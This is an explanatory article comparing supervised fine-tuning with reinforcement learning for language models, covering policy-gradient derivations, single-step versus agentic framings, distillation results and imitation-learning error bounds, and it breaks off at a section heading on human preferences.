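# When to use reinforcement learning for language models: rewards on whole responses and interactive environments

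## Two ways of training and two kinds of task

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This gives it broad knowledge but does not make it consistently answer questions or complete tasks. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to do so, and there are two main methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce examples of the task done well. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the model's own attempts and changes the model so that higher-scoring attempts become more likely.

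Developers typically use both, starting with SFT. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the large-scale use of RL on language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, which learned from human preferences between responses. DeepSeek-R1 later showed that a reward for correct answers could substantially improve mathematical reasoning.

Whether RL is worth the extra resources depends a good deal on the task. In some tasks, the model produces a single response, and a person or program scores it. In others, the model acts, receives a reply, and acts again, perhaps dozens of times. Researchers often call these "single-step" and "multi-step" problems. These names are ambiguous because one response contains hundreds of token choices, and a trainer can count those choices as steps or not without changing the training.

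### Two running examples

A model might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 999 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. It writes out its working (999 numbers, minus 499 even ones, minus 199 multiples of 5, plus the 99 multiples of 10 it has subtracted twice) and ends with an answer, 400, without interacting with anything else along the way. A verifier, here a few lines of code, then compares the final number with the known answer and scores the response 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

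The other example is a software fault. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model to repair faults in Python repositories. One of the tasks they reproduce comes from DeepChem, an open-source library for machine learning in chemistry. A user had built a dataset of ten rows, removed one, and found that the library still reported ten. The reference repair adds only one line to one file, and the difficult part is finding where that line belongs. The model lists files, searches for the function that reports the size, opens it, writes a short script to reproduce the fault, runs the script, reads the output, edits the code, runs the script again, and eventually submits. Each command and its output make up one turn. Suppose the repair takes thirty turns. A separate test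 then runs on the edited code, and the attempt earns 1 if the test passes and 0 otherwise.

Thirty turns is now a modest number. Golubev and colleagues capped attempts at 40 turns in their first stage of RL and at 80 in their second. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found that asking Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls helped keep them checking their guesses against the code instead of reasoning at length. One of the longest sessions in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a user keeps sending the agent corrections, took more than 1,000 agent steps.

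Software repair doesn't have to take many turns, though. Golubev and colleagues point to an earlier system, SWE-RL, in which the model wrote the complete patch in one pass and could not run anything. The same bug can be a single-turn or a multi-turn task, depending on whether the designer of the training set-up gives the model a terminal.

### Copying examples and scoring attempts

In RL theory a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. A pretrained model fits that definition as it stands, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response of $T$ tokens, and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, define the policy's probability for a whole response as the product of its probabilities for the tokens:

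$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which both training methods use.

SFT starts from a demonstration $y^*$, a response that a person or a stronger model wrote. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the demonstration's tokens, averaged over all the demonstrations:

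$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t})$$

The lower the probability the model gives a token in the demonstration, the more that token adds to the loss. A token given probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. The model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, never from tokens it generated itself.

RL has no $y^*$. It has a reward $R(x,y)$, and the objective, which training pushes up, is the expected reward over responses that the model itself samples:

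$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

This is harder to differentiate than it looks. The verifier that returns 1 for "400" contains no $\theta$, so there is no slope to follow from the score back into the model. The parameters enter only through which responses turn up. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of a course on RL from human feedback, works through the standard way round this. Write the expectation as a sum over all possible responses and differentiate the probabilities:

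$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Nobody can compute that sum, and nobody can sample from it either, since $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ is not a probability distribution. But the chain rule for logarithms gives $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Substituting this puts the probability back in front, where it turns the sum into an average over the model's own samples:

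$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big]$$

This is the basic policy gradient, and the algorithm that follows it directly is called REINFORCE. The trainer samples some responses, scores them, multiplies each response's log-probability gradient by its score, and averages the results. Most trainers first subtract a baseline from the score, such as the model's average score on that prompt, and call the difference the advantage. Lambert shows that subtracting a constant baseline does not change the expected gradient, because the response probabilities sum to one for any $\theta$. Their gradients therefore sum to zero, and multiplying that sum by the baseline still gives zero.

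*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes SFT and RL in the same notation, which shows that their updates are similar. SFT raises the log-probability of a response that somebody supplied, while RL raises that of a response the model produced, in proportion to its reward. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) accordingly describes SFT as a policy gradient on a teacher's samples in which every token has an advantage of exactly 1. This is an accurate description of the update's form, but it does not mean that SFT maximizes the RL objective using the teacher's samples. An unbiased estimate from another model's samples must weight each sample by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Zheng and colleagues write out this correction, which the SFT loss omits.

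RL most resembles SFT when the reward is 1 or 0. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at the divisibility question and three of them reach the correct answer, 400. Without a baseline, the seven failures contribute nothing, and the estimated gradient is a tenth of the sum of the log-probability gradients of the three successes. Fine-tuning on those three responses would give a larger gradient in the same direction. At this first update, RL therefore differs from SFT mainly in where the responses come from and how they are selected.

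### Three formal pictures

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a decision problem. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. A language model can be modeled as an MDP in more than one way.

The simplest way to apply reinforcement learning to a language model is to treat the whole response as one action. The prompt is the only state in which the model acts, and the episode ends once the model has responded and received a reward. This setup is called a contextual bandit, after a slot machine that pays out once per pull, and the prompt is the context. *Back to Basics* (2024) argued early on that training on human preferences needs nothing more complex. The model's choice of tokens fully determines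 the text, and the reward arrives only at the end, so there is no need to model the intermediate states.

A finer-grained formulation treats each token as an action. In the formal definition that *From r to Q* (2024) gives, the state consists of the prompt and all the tokens so far, and the available actions are the vocabulary. The next state is the old text with the new token added to the end. Yang and colleagues stress that such deterministic transitions are unusual in RL, where a robot that decides to step left may slip. In text generation, all the randomness comes from the model's sampling. They also report that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, so a reward at the end counts in full for the earliest token. A 300-token answer to the divisibility question is one decision under the whole-response formulation and 300 under this one. Both conventions are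 in regular use. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), programs that learn a separate value estimate for each partial text work token by token, while those that compute one advantage for the completion work with whole responses.

The agent setting needs a different kind of process, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Golubev and colleagues describe for software repair. The true state is the complete condition of the machine, including every file and running process. The model has no access to this state and receives only observations, such as the text that a command prints. Its action is a command, usually preceded by reasoning, and it chooses that action based on the whole history of earlier commands and replies. The machine then generates the reply, and the model does not control its wording.

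*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole-response and agent pictures element by element. The table below adds the token-by-token picture, as Yang and colleagues define it, between the two.

| | Whole response as one action | Each token as an action | Agent in an environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt; the episode ends after one response | The prompt and the tokens so far | A changing state of the world, which the model sees only through observations |
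| Action | A complete text | The next token | Text, or an operation such as a tool call |
| Transition | Certain: straight to the end | Certain: the token joins the text | Uncertain: depends on the state and the action |
| Reward | One number for the response | Usually zero until the last token, then one number | A reward for completing the task, with optional rewards for progress |
| Objective | Expected reward | Expected reward, usually with $\gamma=1$ | Expected sum of rewards over the run, with $\gamma$ below 1 |

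The agent column describes what the framework allows, but actual training often uses less of it. Golubev and colleagues rewarded their agent only at the end of the run, apart from a penalty for taking too many turns. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise defines a single reward, given at termination. In practice, then, the two columns differ less in their rewards than the table suggests, and most of the difference is in their transitions.

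An agent's run can be divided into actions in different ways. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training an agent model called ROME, argues against treating each token as an action because the vast majority of tokens have no effect outside the text. It instead groups the tokens that jointly bring about one change in the environment into a single action. The DeepChem repair would then have about thirty actions instead of many thousands. The rule "next state equals old text plus new token" also fails to describe what the model reads when software rewrites the agent's context. In *Agent-R1* (2025), the environment constructs each new observation, so it can summarize or reorganize what came before. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built software that does this when the history gets too long. It replaces bulky old outputs with short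 stubs, and if that doesn't save enough room, it has the model summarize the oldest turns.

### One reward at the end

The whole-response and token-by-token views of a language model give the same training update for the most common kind of reward, although they seem to be rival theories of what the model is doing. Jang (2026) gives the proof in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* to correct his own podcast remark that multi-step RL on language models has higher variance.

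Treat the response as one action, and the gradient estimate from one sample is the reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability:

$$\hat g_{\text{single}}=R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Treat each token as an action, and RL theory weights each one by its return-to-go $G_t$, the sum of the rewards from that point onward, because an action cannot affect rewards that came before it:

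$$\hat g_{\text{multi}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

If the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end, the rewards from any token onward add up to that final number, so $G_t=R(y)$ for every $t$. $R(y)$ then factors out of the sum, and $\hat g_{\text{multi}}=\hat g_{\text{single}}$ on every sample, not just on average. The model therefore learns the same thing whether the 300-token answer is treated as one step or 300.

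The proof has conditions, and practice bends some of them. It needs $\gamma=1$, since discounting would give early tokens less credit than late ones. A baseline that varies from token to token makes the estimates differ on a given sample, although they still agree on average as long as the baseline depends only on the text so far. The condition that causes real trouble is that the model being trained must be the model that produced the samples. For efficiency, trainers usually sample a large batch and then make several updates from it, so later updates use text from a slightly older model. Zheng and colleagues show what happens then. The exact whole-response gradient must carry the ratio of new to old probability for the entire response, which is a product of one ratio per token, whereas the usual token-level method applies each token's own ratio separately. Writing each ratio as $1+\delta_t$,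 they find that the token-level method is a first-order approximation:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

This approximation is accurate when every $\delta_t$ is tiny. But if each of 1,000 tokens has become one per cent more likely, the right-hand side is 11, while the true product is about 21,000. This error is a reason to keep the sampling model and the trained model close together, but it doesn't support the idea that tokens are really steps.

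*RL in Name Only?* (2025) uses the equivalence more polemically, arguing that when the states are just past tokens and every token shares one final reward, the supposed sequential problem reduces to a contextual bandit. It concludes that GRPO, a popular method that scores each attempt against others at the same prompt, amounts to on-policy filtered SFT, which means fine-tuning on the model's own attempts after filtering them by outcome. The structural argument is correct, and Jang's algebra shows it compactly, but the title goes further by suggesting that the method is barely RL. Being on-policy matters a great deal, because a model that keeps sampling afresh as it changes gets data that no fixed set of demonstrations contains.

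The same algebra reaches further than the single response, to the thirty-turn repair. Call the complete run $\tau$, with observations $o_t$, actions $a_t$ and history $h_t$. Its probability is a product of two kinds of factor, the model's and the environment's:

$$p_\theta(\tau)=p(o_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

When we take the logarithm and differentiate, the environment's terms have zero gradient because they don't contain $\theta$, as Lambert shows for RL in general. For example, updating the model does not change a Python interpreter. This leaves $R(\tau)$ times the sum of the log-probability gradients of the tokens the model wrote across all thirty turns, which is the same formula as for the arithmetic question.

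The policy gradient has no terms for the environment's tokens, so in code a mask removes them from the loss. *Selective Rollout* (2026) feeds the whole run through the model but counts only the action tokens in the loss. It reports that omitting the mask is wrong and destabilizes training, with large jumps in the gradient whenever the environment prints something unexpected. The policy gradient needs this mask, but other stages of training may not. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares agents whose earlier SFT covered only actions with agents that also learned to predict what the terminal would print. After RL, the two kinds of agent were similarly certain about how to begin a command, but they differed later in the command, where the model picks arguments, flags and file paths. One agent with the extra training solved a task by trying launch settings for a virtual machine one at a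 time until a memory configuration worked.

### What an environment changes

The two examples use the same formula but differ in what goes into it. For the arithmetic question, the trainer can generate attempts with the model alone and then call the verifier. For the repair, every attempt needs a working copy of the repository that runs each command and returns the actual result. The environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient, but they still affect which runs occur.

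Intermediate rewards are one reason the number of steps matters. Suppose the repair earns 1 point at turn 8 for a script that reproduces the fault, and another at turn 30 for passing the test. A method that scores the whole run weights every token by 2, while one that uses the return-to-go weights tokens by 2 up to turn 8 and by 1 afterwards, because nothing done after turn 8 can have helped with the script. The expected gradient is the same either way, but the whole-run version is noisier, contrary to what Jang had said on the podcast. Jang adds that assigning credit step by step rarely helps with language models, because helpfulness, a valid solution and passing tests are often properties of the finished sequence, and rewards for single tokens are easy to get wrong. Intermediate rewards can also be used outside agent tasks. Yang and colleagues describe reward models that grade each step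 of a mathematical solution, and a trainer could use one on the divisibility question.

Actions with consequences are more specific to environments. A model that miscounts the multiples of 5 can write "that's wrong" and continue, losing only some tokens, but an edit to a repository stays until something undoes it. Gupta and colleagues track this across about 154,000 runs. They treat the repository as a map from file paths to file contents and measure, after each edit, how much of a known correct fix is still missing. The measure starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the fix is complete, but in some runs it rises along the way because the agent has removed good work. Commands can also have effects the model didn't intend. In their example, a request to change one occurrence of a function call silently changes every match. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the subject, lists the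 same features when it distinguishes interactive training from the bandit case: the effect of an action is typically unknown and may be random, the reward may come late, and some actions may be irreversible.

An interactive environment also gives the model information from outside. In a demonstration that Golubev and colleagues wrote for their untrained model, an agent runs a script that should list the first ten primes, and the output includes 4, 6, 8 and 9. From this, the agent learns what kind of mistake to look for, and it finds a loop that stops one number too early. A capable model might have found that bug by reading the code, but it could not have worked out, by reading or thinking, which version of a package is installed on the machine or what an unopened file contains.

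A very long chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer, is therefore still a single turn. A model may spend 50,000 tokens on the divisibility question, trying three methods and checking each against the others, but it writes all of those tokens itself, and they change the "state" only by making it longer. The overview just cited leaves thinking tokens inside the bandit setting. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found that, for the same total number of tokens, further interaction could help agents more than longer reasoning at each step, because interaction brings in information while reasoning improves the use of what the model already has. The divisibility question would become multi-turn if the model had a Python interpreter and used it to loop over the 999 numbers and read the count. The interpreter's first reply would start a second turn.

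## The view that good demonstrations are enough

When somebody can already do a task well, the obvious way to teach it to a model is to train the model on demonstrations. People who favour SFT think this is usually enough, and that RL is worth the trouble only where good examples are missing.

Part of their case is that SFT gives a model more to learn from in each example. A 300-token worked answer to the divisibility question gives SFT 300 targets, while RL gets a single 1 or 0 for the same length of text. RL also depends on luck, because it can strengthen a successful attempt only after the model has produced one, which may take a long time on a hard task. The AI company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sampled 16 attempts at each question. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries on average, about 85 per cent of such groups contain no success. Under GRPO, sixteen zeros give every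 attempt an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. With SFT, a demonstration is just as usable even if the model would never have solved the problem itself.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) observe in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that imitation often needs less data than RL and trains much more stably, because the learner doesn't have to explore. The demonstrations stay fixed during training, whereas an RL run generates its own data, so an update that makes the model worse also worsens the attempts it learns from next.

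Synthetic examples are also much cheaper than human-annotated ones. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human-annotated example at $0.50 to $1.00 and that of a synthetic one at about a tenth of a cent. At those prices, 800,000 examples would cost at least $400,000 from people and about $800 from a model, though long reasoning traces would cost more than a tenth of a cent each. Training compute in their experiments cost less than a tenth of a cent per example, but that figure covers SFT and a method that learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, so it excludes the cost of sampling new attempts.

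*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares the compute used by SFT and RL. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents, SFT on short passages written by a teacher model reached 50.4% accuracy in 0.37 node-hours, or about 22 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. Two RL methods starting from the same model needed 1.67 and 2.09 node-hours to pass that score. The teacher continued the student's own partial attempts, so the SFT wasn't plain copying. The comparison also stops at 50.4%, so it doesn't show how accurate RL would have become with more training.

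### Distillation against RL on the same model

Distillation means training a small student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* directly compares distillation with RL. DeepSeek first trained its 671-billion-parameter model R1 through several stages of SFT and RL. It then collected 800,000 samples with R1's help and fine-tuned smaller open models on them, without RL. To test whether a small model could have performed as well without a teacher, DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, for more than 10,000 steps with mathematics, coding and science questions.

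| Benchmark | 32B model, RL only | 32B model, copying R1 | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every benchmark, by more than 25 points on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that a small model relying on large-scale RL needs enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. Its early attempts at RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters had gone even worse. The models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer, and their AIME scores barely changed, while a distilled 7B model scored 55.5%. RL can still help small models, though. DeepSeek later ran it on another 7B model, Qwen2-Math, which reached 22.3%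 on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

The two models in the 32B experiment differed in training data as well as training method. One received hundreds of thousands of worked solutions from a far larger model, and the other received questions with a way to check the answers. The comparison is fair for a developer who could do either, but it shows the value of R1's solutions at least as much as that of SFT.

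Results from 2026 suggest that the teacher and the number of demonstrations matter a lot. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) used a modest 14B teacher for most of their students. They found that RL on the same questions beat distillation in almost every case, and that distillation followed by RL beat both. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) used only 128 hard problems, with one teacher solution for each. SFT on those solutions raised a 1.7B model's average score by 3.0 points, and with so few demonstrations, the student memorized one path per problem. Two RL methods that started the student partway through the teacher's solution and gradually removed that help raised the score by 9.0 and 10.5 points.

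Tool calling looks more favourable to SFT. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three sets of tool-calling examples. When the test questions came from the same source as the training data, SFT did best in 15 of the 18 combinations. GRPO did best in only two, although it used substantially more compute per example. (On the other datasets GRPO had a slight edge, averaging less than a point, which bears on the separate question of whether SFT generalizes.)

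The SFT runs in those 15 wins used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Laskar and colleagues also tried ordinary SFT, which updates every weight, on the 4B model. It scored 80.4, 22.8 and 44.1 on the three datasets, below GRPO's 83.3, 25.5 and 46.1 at that size. So at 4B the winner depended on which kind of SFT they used. The test also favors copying, because an answer counts as correct only if it reproduces every reference call.

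### The chemistry tool study

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out to show in *One Policy Is Enough* that a single model trained partly with RL could replace an elaborate tree search. They also compared the training methods separately, and SFT alone beat RL alone on all three models they tried.

The questions require a chain of two to six tool calls. A typical one asks for a compound's identifier in a chemical database and then for its molecular weight. The model can't write the second call until the first has returned the identifier, which makes this a short multi-turn task. Every question has a reference chain of correct calls. SFT trained the model to imitate 1,394 of these chains, each ending in a full-sentence answer. RL ran for 100 steps over 1,566 questions with five attempts at each, and the reward measured how closely each attempt's calls matched the reference chain.

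The table gives each model's tool F1 and pass rate. Tool F1 combines precision, the share of the model's calls that belong in the reference chain, with recall, the share of the reference calls that the model made. The pass rate is the share of final answers that a judge model accepted.

| Model and measure | Untrained | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, tool F1 | 85.62 | 93.54 | 92.11 | 95.76 |
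| Qwen-2.5-7B, pass rate | 54.0 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tool F1 | 51.25 | 94.75 | 94.47 | 95.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pass rate | 24.5 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, tool F1 | 80.21 | 93.41 | 84.45 | 95.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, pass rate | 53.0 | 65.5 | 57.0 | 68.0 |

On three models, SFT led RL on tool F1 by 1.43, 0.28 and 8.96 points, and on pass rate by 5.5, 7.0 and 8.5 points. The test had 200 questions, so a 5.5-point lead is eleven questions and could be partly luck, though that is less likely given that SFT led on all three models.

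Dariani and colleagues explain the two gaps differently. Both methods learned tool use from the same reference chains, but SFT trained the model on them token by token, while RL used them to give each attempt a single score. The large gap on Qwen3-4B fits this explanation. The untrained model made 74% of the required calls. RL raised that to 77%, whereas SFT, which showed the model the missing calls, raised it to 93%.

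A simpler explanation for the pass rate is that the reward did not score the final answer. SFT trained the model to write complete answers, whereas RL gave it no signal about them, so this part of the result counts against the reward more than against RL. Fixing the reward was hard, however. When the researchers added credit for reporting the values the tools returned, they required exact matches. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within one per cent, and training with this reward was the least stable of the versions they tried.

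RL after SFT gave the best tool F1 on every model. But on Llama it lowered the pass rate from 69.5 to 64.0, perhaps because the model kept optimizing its tool calls with nothing to preserve the quality of its answers.

### Why small errors can compound

The reference chains in the chemistry study contain only successful calls. A model trained to copy them gets no practice responding to error messages, but it will receive one as soon as it gets an argument wrong. Dariani and colleagues show a model using the wrong argument name, reading the error and repeating the call with the right name. They argue that supervision cannot have taught it to recover. The reference chains didn't teach it this, but the model may have been able to recover from errors before either kind of training.

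This mismatch between the situations in the demonstrations and those the model gets itself into is called covariate shift, and it underlies the classic objection to imitation. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. In situations the expert would reach, the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability $\epsilon$ at each step.

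The chance that the first departure comes at step $t$ is then at most $\epsilon$. After it, the learner may be somewhere that no demonstration covers, so assume the worst, a cost of 1 at that step and at every later one. That makes $T-t+1$ costly steps. Adding up over all the places where the first departure could happen gives

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)\;=\;\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\;\le\;T^2\epsilon$$

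At an error rate of 1% per turn, the sum for the thirty-turn DeepChem repair is 4.65 wasted turns, and the looser bound $T^2\epsilon$ is 9. If each mistake spoiled only its own turn, the expected loss would be 0.3 turns. Doubling the repair to sixty turns roughly quadruples the worst case, to 18.3, but only doubles the loss from isolated mistakes, to 0.6.

Ross and colleagues point to problems where the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's does grow this way. In many tasks, though, mistakes are easier to undo. An agent that opens the wrong file can usually close it and open another. If an expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, the gap grows only in proportion to $T$, provided that the learner's error rate is low in the situations it reaches itself. Their algorithm DAgger aims for that low error rate by having the expert label the learner's own runs.

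The loss also stops growing with the square of the number of turns when only the final test counts, as in software repair, because an attempt can then lose at most one point. Longer attempts are still more likely to fail. If errors are independent and any error ruins the repair, a learner with a 1% error rate per turn succeeds 74% of the time over thirty turns and 55% over sixty.

### The reply from log loss

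Foster and colleagues question the objection's assumption that the error rate per turn stays fixed as the task gets longer. A sixty-turn demonstration contains twice as many choices to learn from as a thirty-turn one, so the error rate might fall. Earlier analyses, which counted wrong choices, could not show that it falls enough to offset the extra turns. Foster and colleagues show that it does when training minimizes the log loss, the ordinary SFT loss.

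Let $\pi^*$ be the expert, $\hat\pi$ the learner, $J$ the expected total reward, and $R$ the largest total reward a run can earn. The learner picks its policy from a set $\Pi$ after seeing $n$ demonstrations, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Apart from constant factors, the older bound was

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;R\,T\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

and the new one, for a deterministic expert, is

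$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The factor $T$ has gone. Suppose the logarithm equals 100 and the task is pass-or-fail, so that $R=1$. Then 8,000 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within 10 percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes 30 turns or 300. (The 100 is only for illustration. It would be far larger for a real language model.)

The proof relies on the SFT loss being a sum of log-probabilities over a complete demonstration, so minimizing it fits the expert's distribution over whole runs. By standard statistical theory, the squared Hellinger distance $D^2$ between the learned and expert distributions is then at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. This distance is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

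Next, let $\rho$ be the probability that learner and expert choose differently at least once in a run. The learner can lose reward only if this happens, and it can lose at most $R$, so the gap in performance is at most $R\rho$. The proof depends on $\rho$ being the same whichever of the two is acting, which holds because their runs are indistinguishable until the first disagreement. The probability of disagreement on the expert's runs, which the demonstrations cover, is therefore also the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choices when acting on its own. For a deterministic expert, $\rho$ is at most $4D^2$, and combining the inequalities gives the new bound.

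This is consistent with the earlier theorem. A learner that errs on 1% of turns departs from the expert in 26% of thirty-turn runs. To depart no more often over sixty turns, it must err on only about 0.5% of them. The earlier theorem describes what happens if the error rate stays at 1% as runs get longer, but under the conditions given in the new result, the same number of longer demonstrations is enough to lower that rate.

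Those conditions are demanding. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. It must also share parameters across steps, because with a separate policy for every step, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with $T$ and the dependence on length would return. The full result also requires an expert that always makes the same choice in the same situation. With a random expert, the error can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step also carries its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.

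Foster and colleagues tested the theory with learners that had the same architecture as their experts. Longer runs did not make imitation noticeably worse in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but they did in a small language task that required closing a string of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute the worse imitation to the expert, which needed a more complex network for longer strings.

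### A small model copying a large one

Shared parameters is the easiest of these conditions to meet, because a transformer applies the same weights at every token. Determinism usually fails, because a teacher that samples its responses can solve the same problem in several ways. The slower rate then applies, but for a task with one pass-or-fail reward it still doesn't depend explicitly on length.

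The real difficulty is that the learner may be unable to represent its target exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student, and proves that in such cases the error can grow with length again. In its construction, some policy available to the student lies within a squared distance $\varepsilon^2$ of the teacher, but next-token training finds one whose squared distance is of the order of $\varepsilon^2T$ for a response of $T$ tokens, up to a ceiling. If the best available student has a squared distance of 0.001, this could become about 0.3 for a 300-token response, ignoring constants. This happens because the loss measures fit at each token, and the policy with the best token-by-token fit may not be the one that best imitates whole responses.

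That is a worst case, and DeepSeek's results show that the effect can be much milder in practice. Its 32B student almost certainly could not represent the 671B teacher, R1, exactly, yet it came within eight points of R1 on AIME, where models write very long solutions. Foster and colleagues also show that the horizon-free guarantee still holds under some kinds of mismatch, if the student can come close to the teacher by a stricter measure that heavily penalizes giving too little probability to what the teacher does.

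For agents, mismatch can come from differences in knowledge as well as size. Rohatgi and colleagues mention experts with privileged information, meaning information the student lacks, which is a familiar problem in robotics. For example, a DeepChem maintainer demonstrating the repair knows the library and opens the right file at once. A student that has only read the bug report can copy the command in training, but on a new fault it won't know which file to open, and it has never seen anyone search for one.

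### What copying cannot supply

Even when every condition is met, these theorems bound only the gap between the student and the teacher. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the teacher performs well. If a teacher repairs 40% of faults, a student that imitates it perfectly also repairs 40%. A trainer can do somewhat better by keeping only the demonstrations that pass a test, since the student then copies a more successful set of examples. This requires a way to check the results and a teacher that sometimes succeeds.

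Without a stronger teacher, a model could supply its own demonstrations. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) tested this by sampling a 4B model's attempts at a synthetic counting task and fine-tuning the model once on the good ones. This did not improve accuracy when the model always chose its most likely next token, whereas GRPO did. The evidence is thin because it covers only one task and one model, and several rounds of filtering might have worked better.

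Human experts can supply demonstrations for some tasks, but *DeepSeek-R1* argues that their solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model would benefit from copying. DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, learned without any such solutions, and RL alone raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 built on that work, so the demonstrations that served the 32B student so well were partly a product of RL. DeepSeek recommends distillation as economical and effective, but it expects that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

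## The view that helpfulness needs a judge of whole responses

Demonstrations suit tasks with a fairly definite thing to copy, such as a chain of tool calls. A summary or a letter of apology can be good in many different wordings, and its quality often depends on the whole text. A summary may be accurate in every line and still omit the one fact the reader needed, and an excuse at the end can spoil an otherwise gracious apology. Supporters of RL for such tasks therefore argue for scoring the finished response. They add that judging is easier than writing, since many people who couldn't write a good summary of a long article can tell which of two summaries is better.

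SFT instead compares a model's output with a demonstration word by word. Suppose the demonstration summarizes a tenant's post as "Landlord kept my deposit, should I sue?" A model inclined to write "Is it worth going to court to get my deposit back?" has the content right, but the SFT loss treats most of its word choices as mistakes. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, finds this objection intuitive but weak, because SFT works well in practice. Goldberg gives more weight to an argument from learning theory. Demonstrations provide only positive feedback, so a teacher who omits important examples can leave the learner with a wrong rule. A learner that proposes its own answers and gets a bad score for the wrong ones can correct the rule.

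### From word overlap to human preferences

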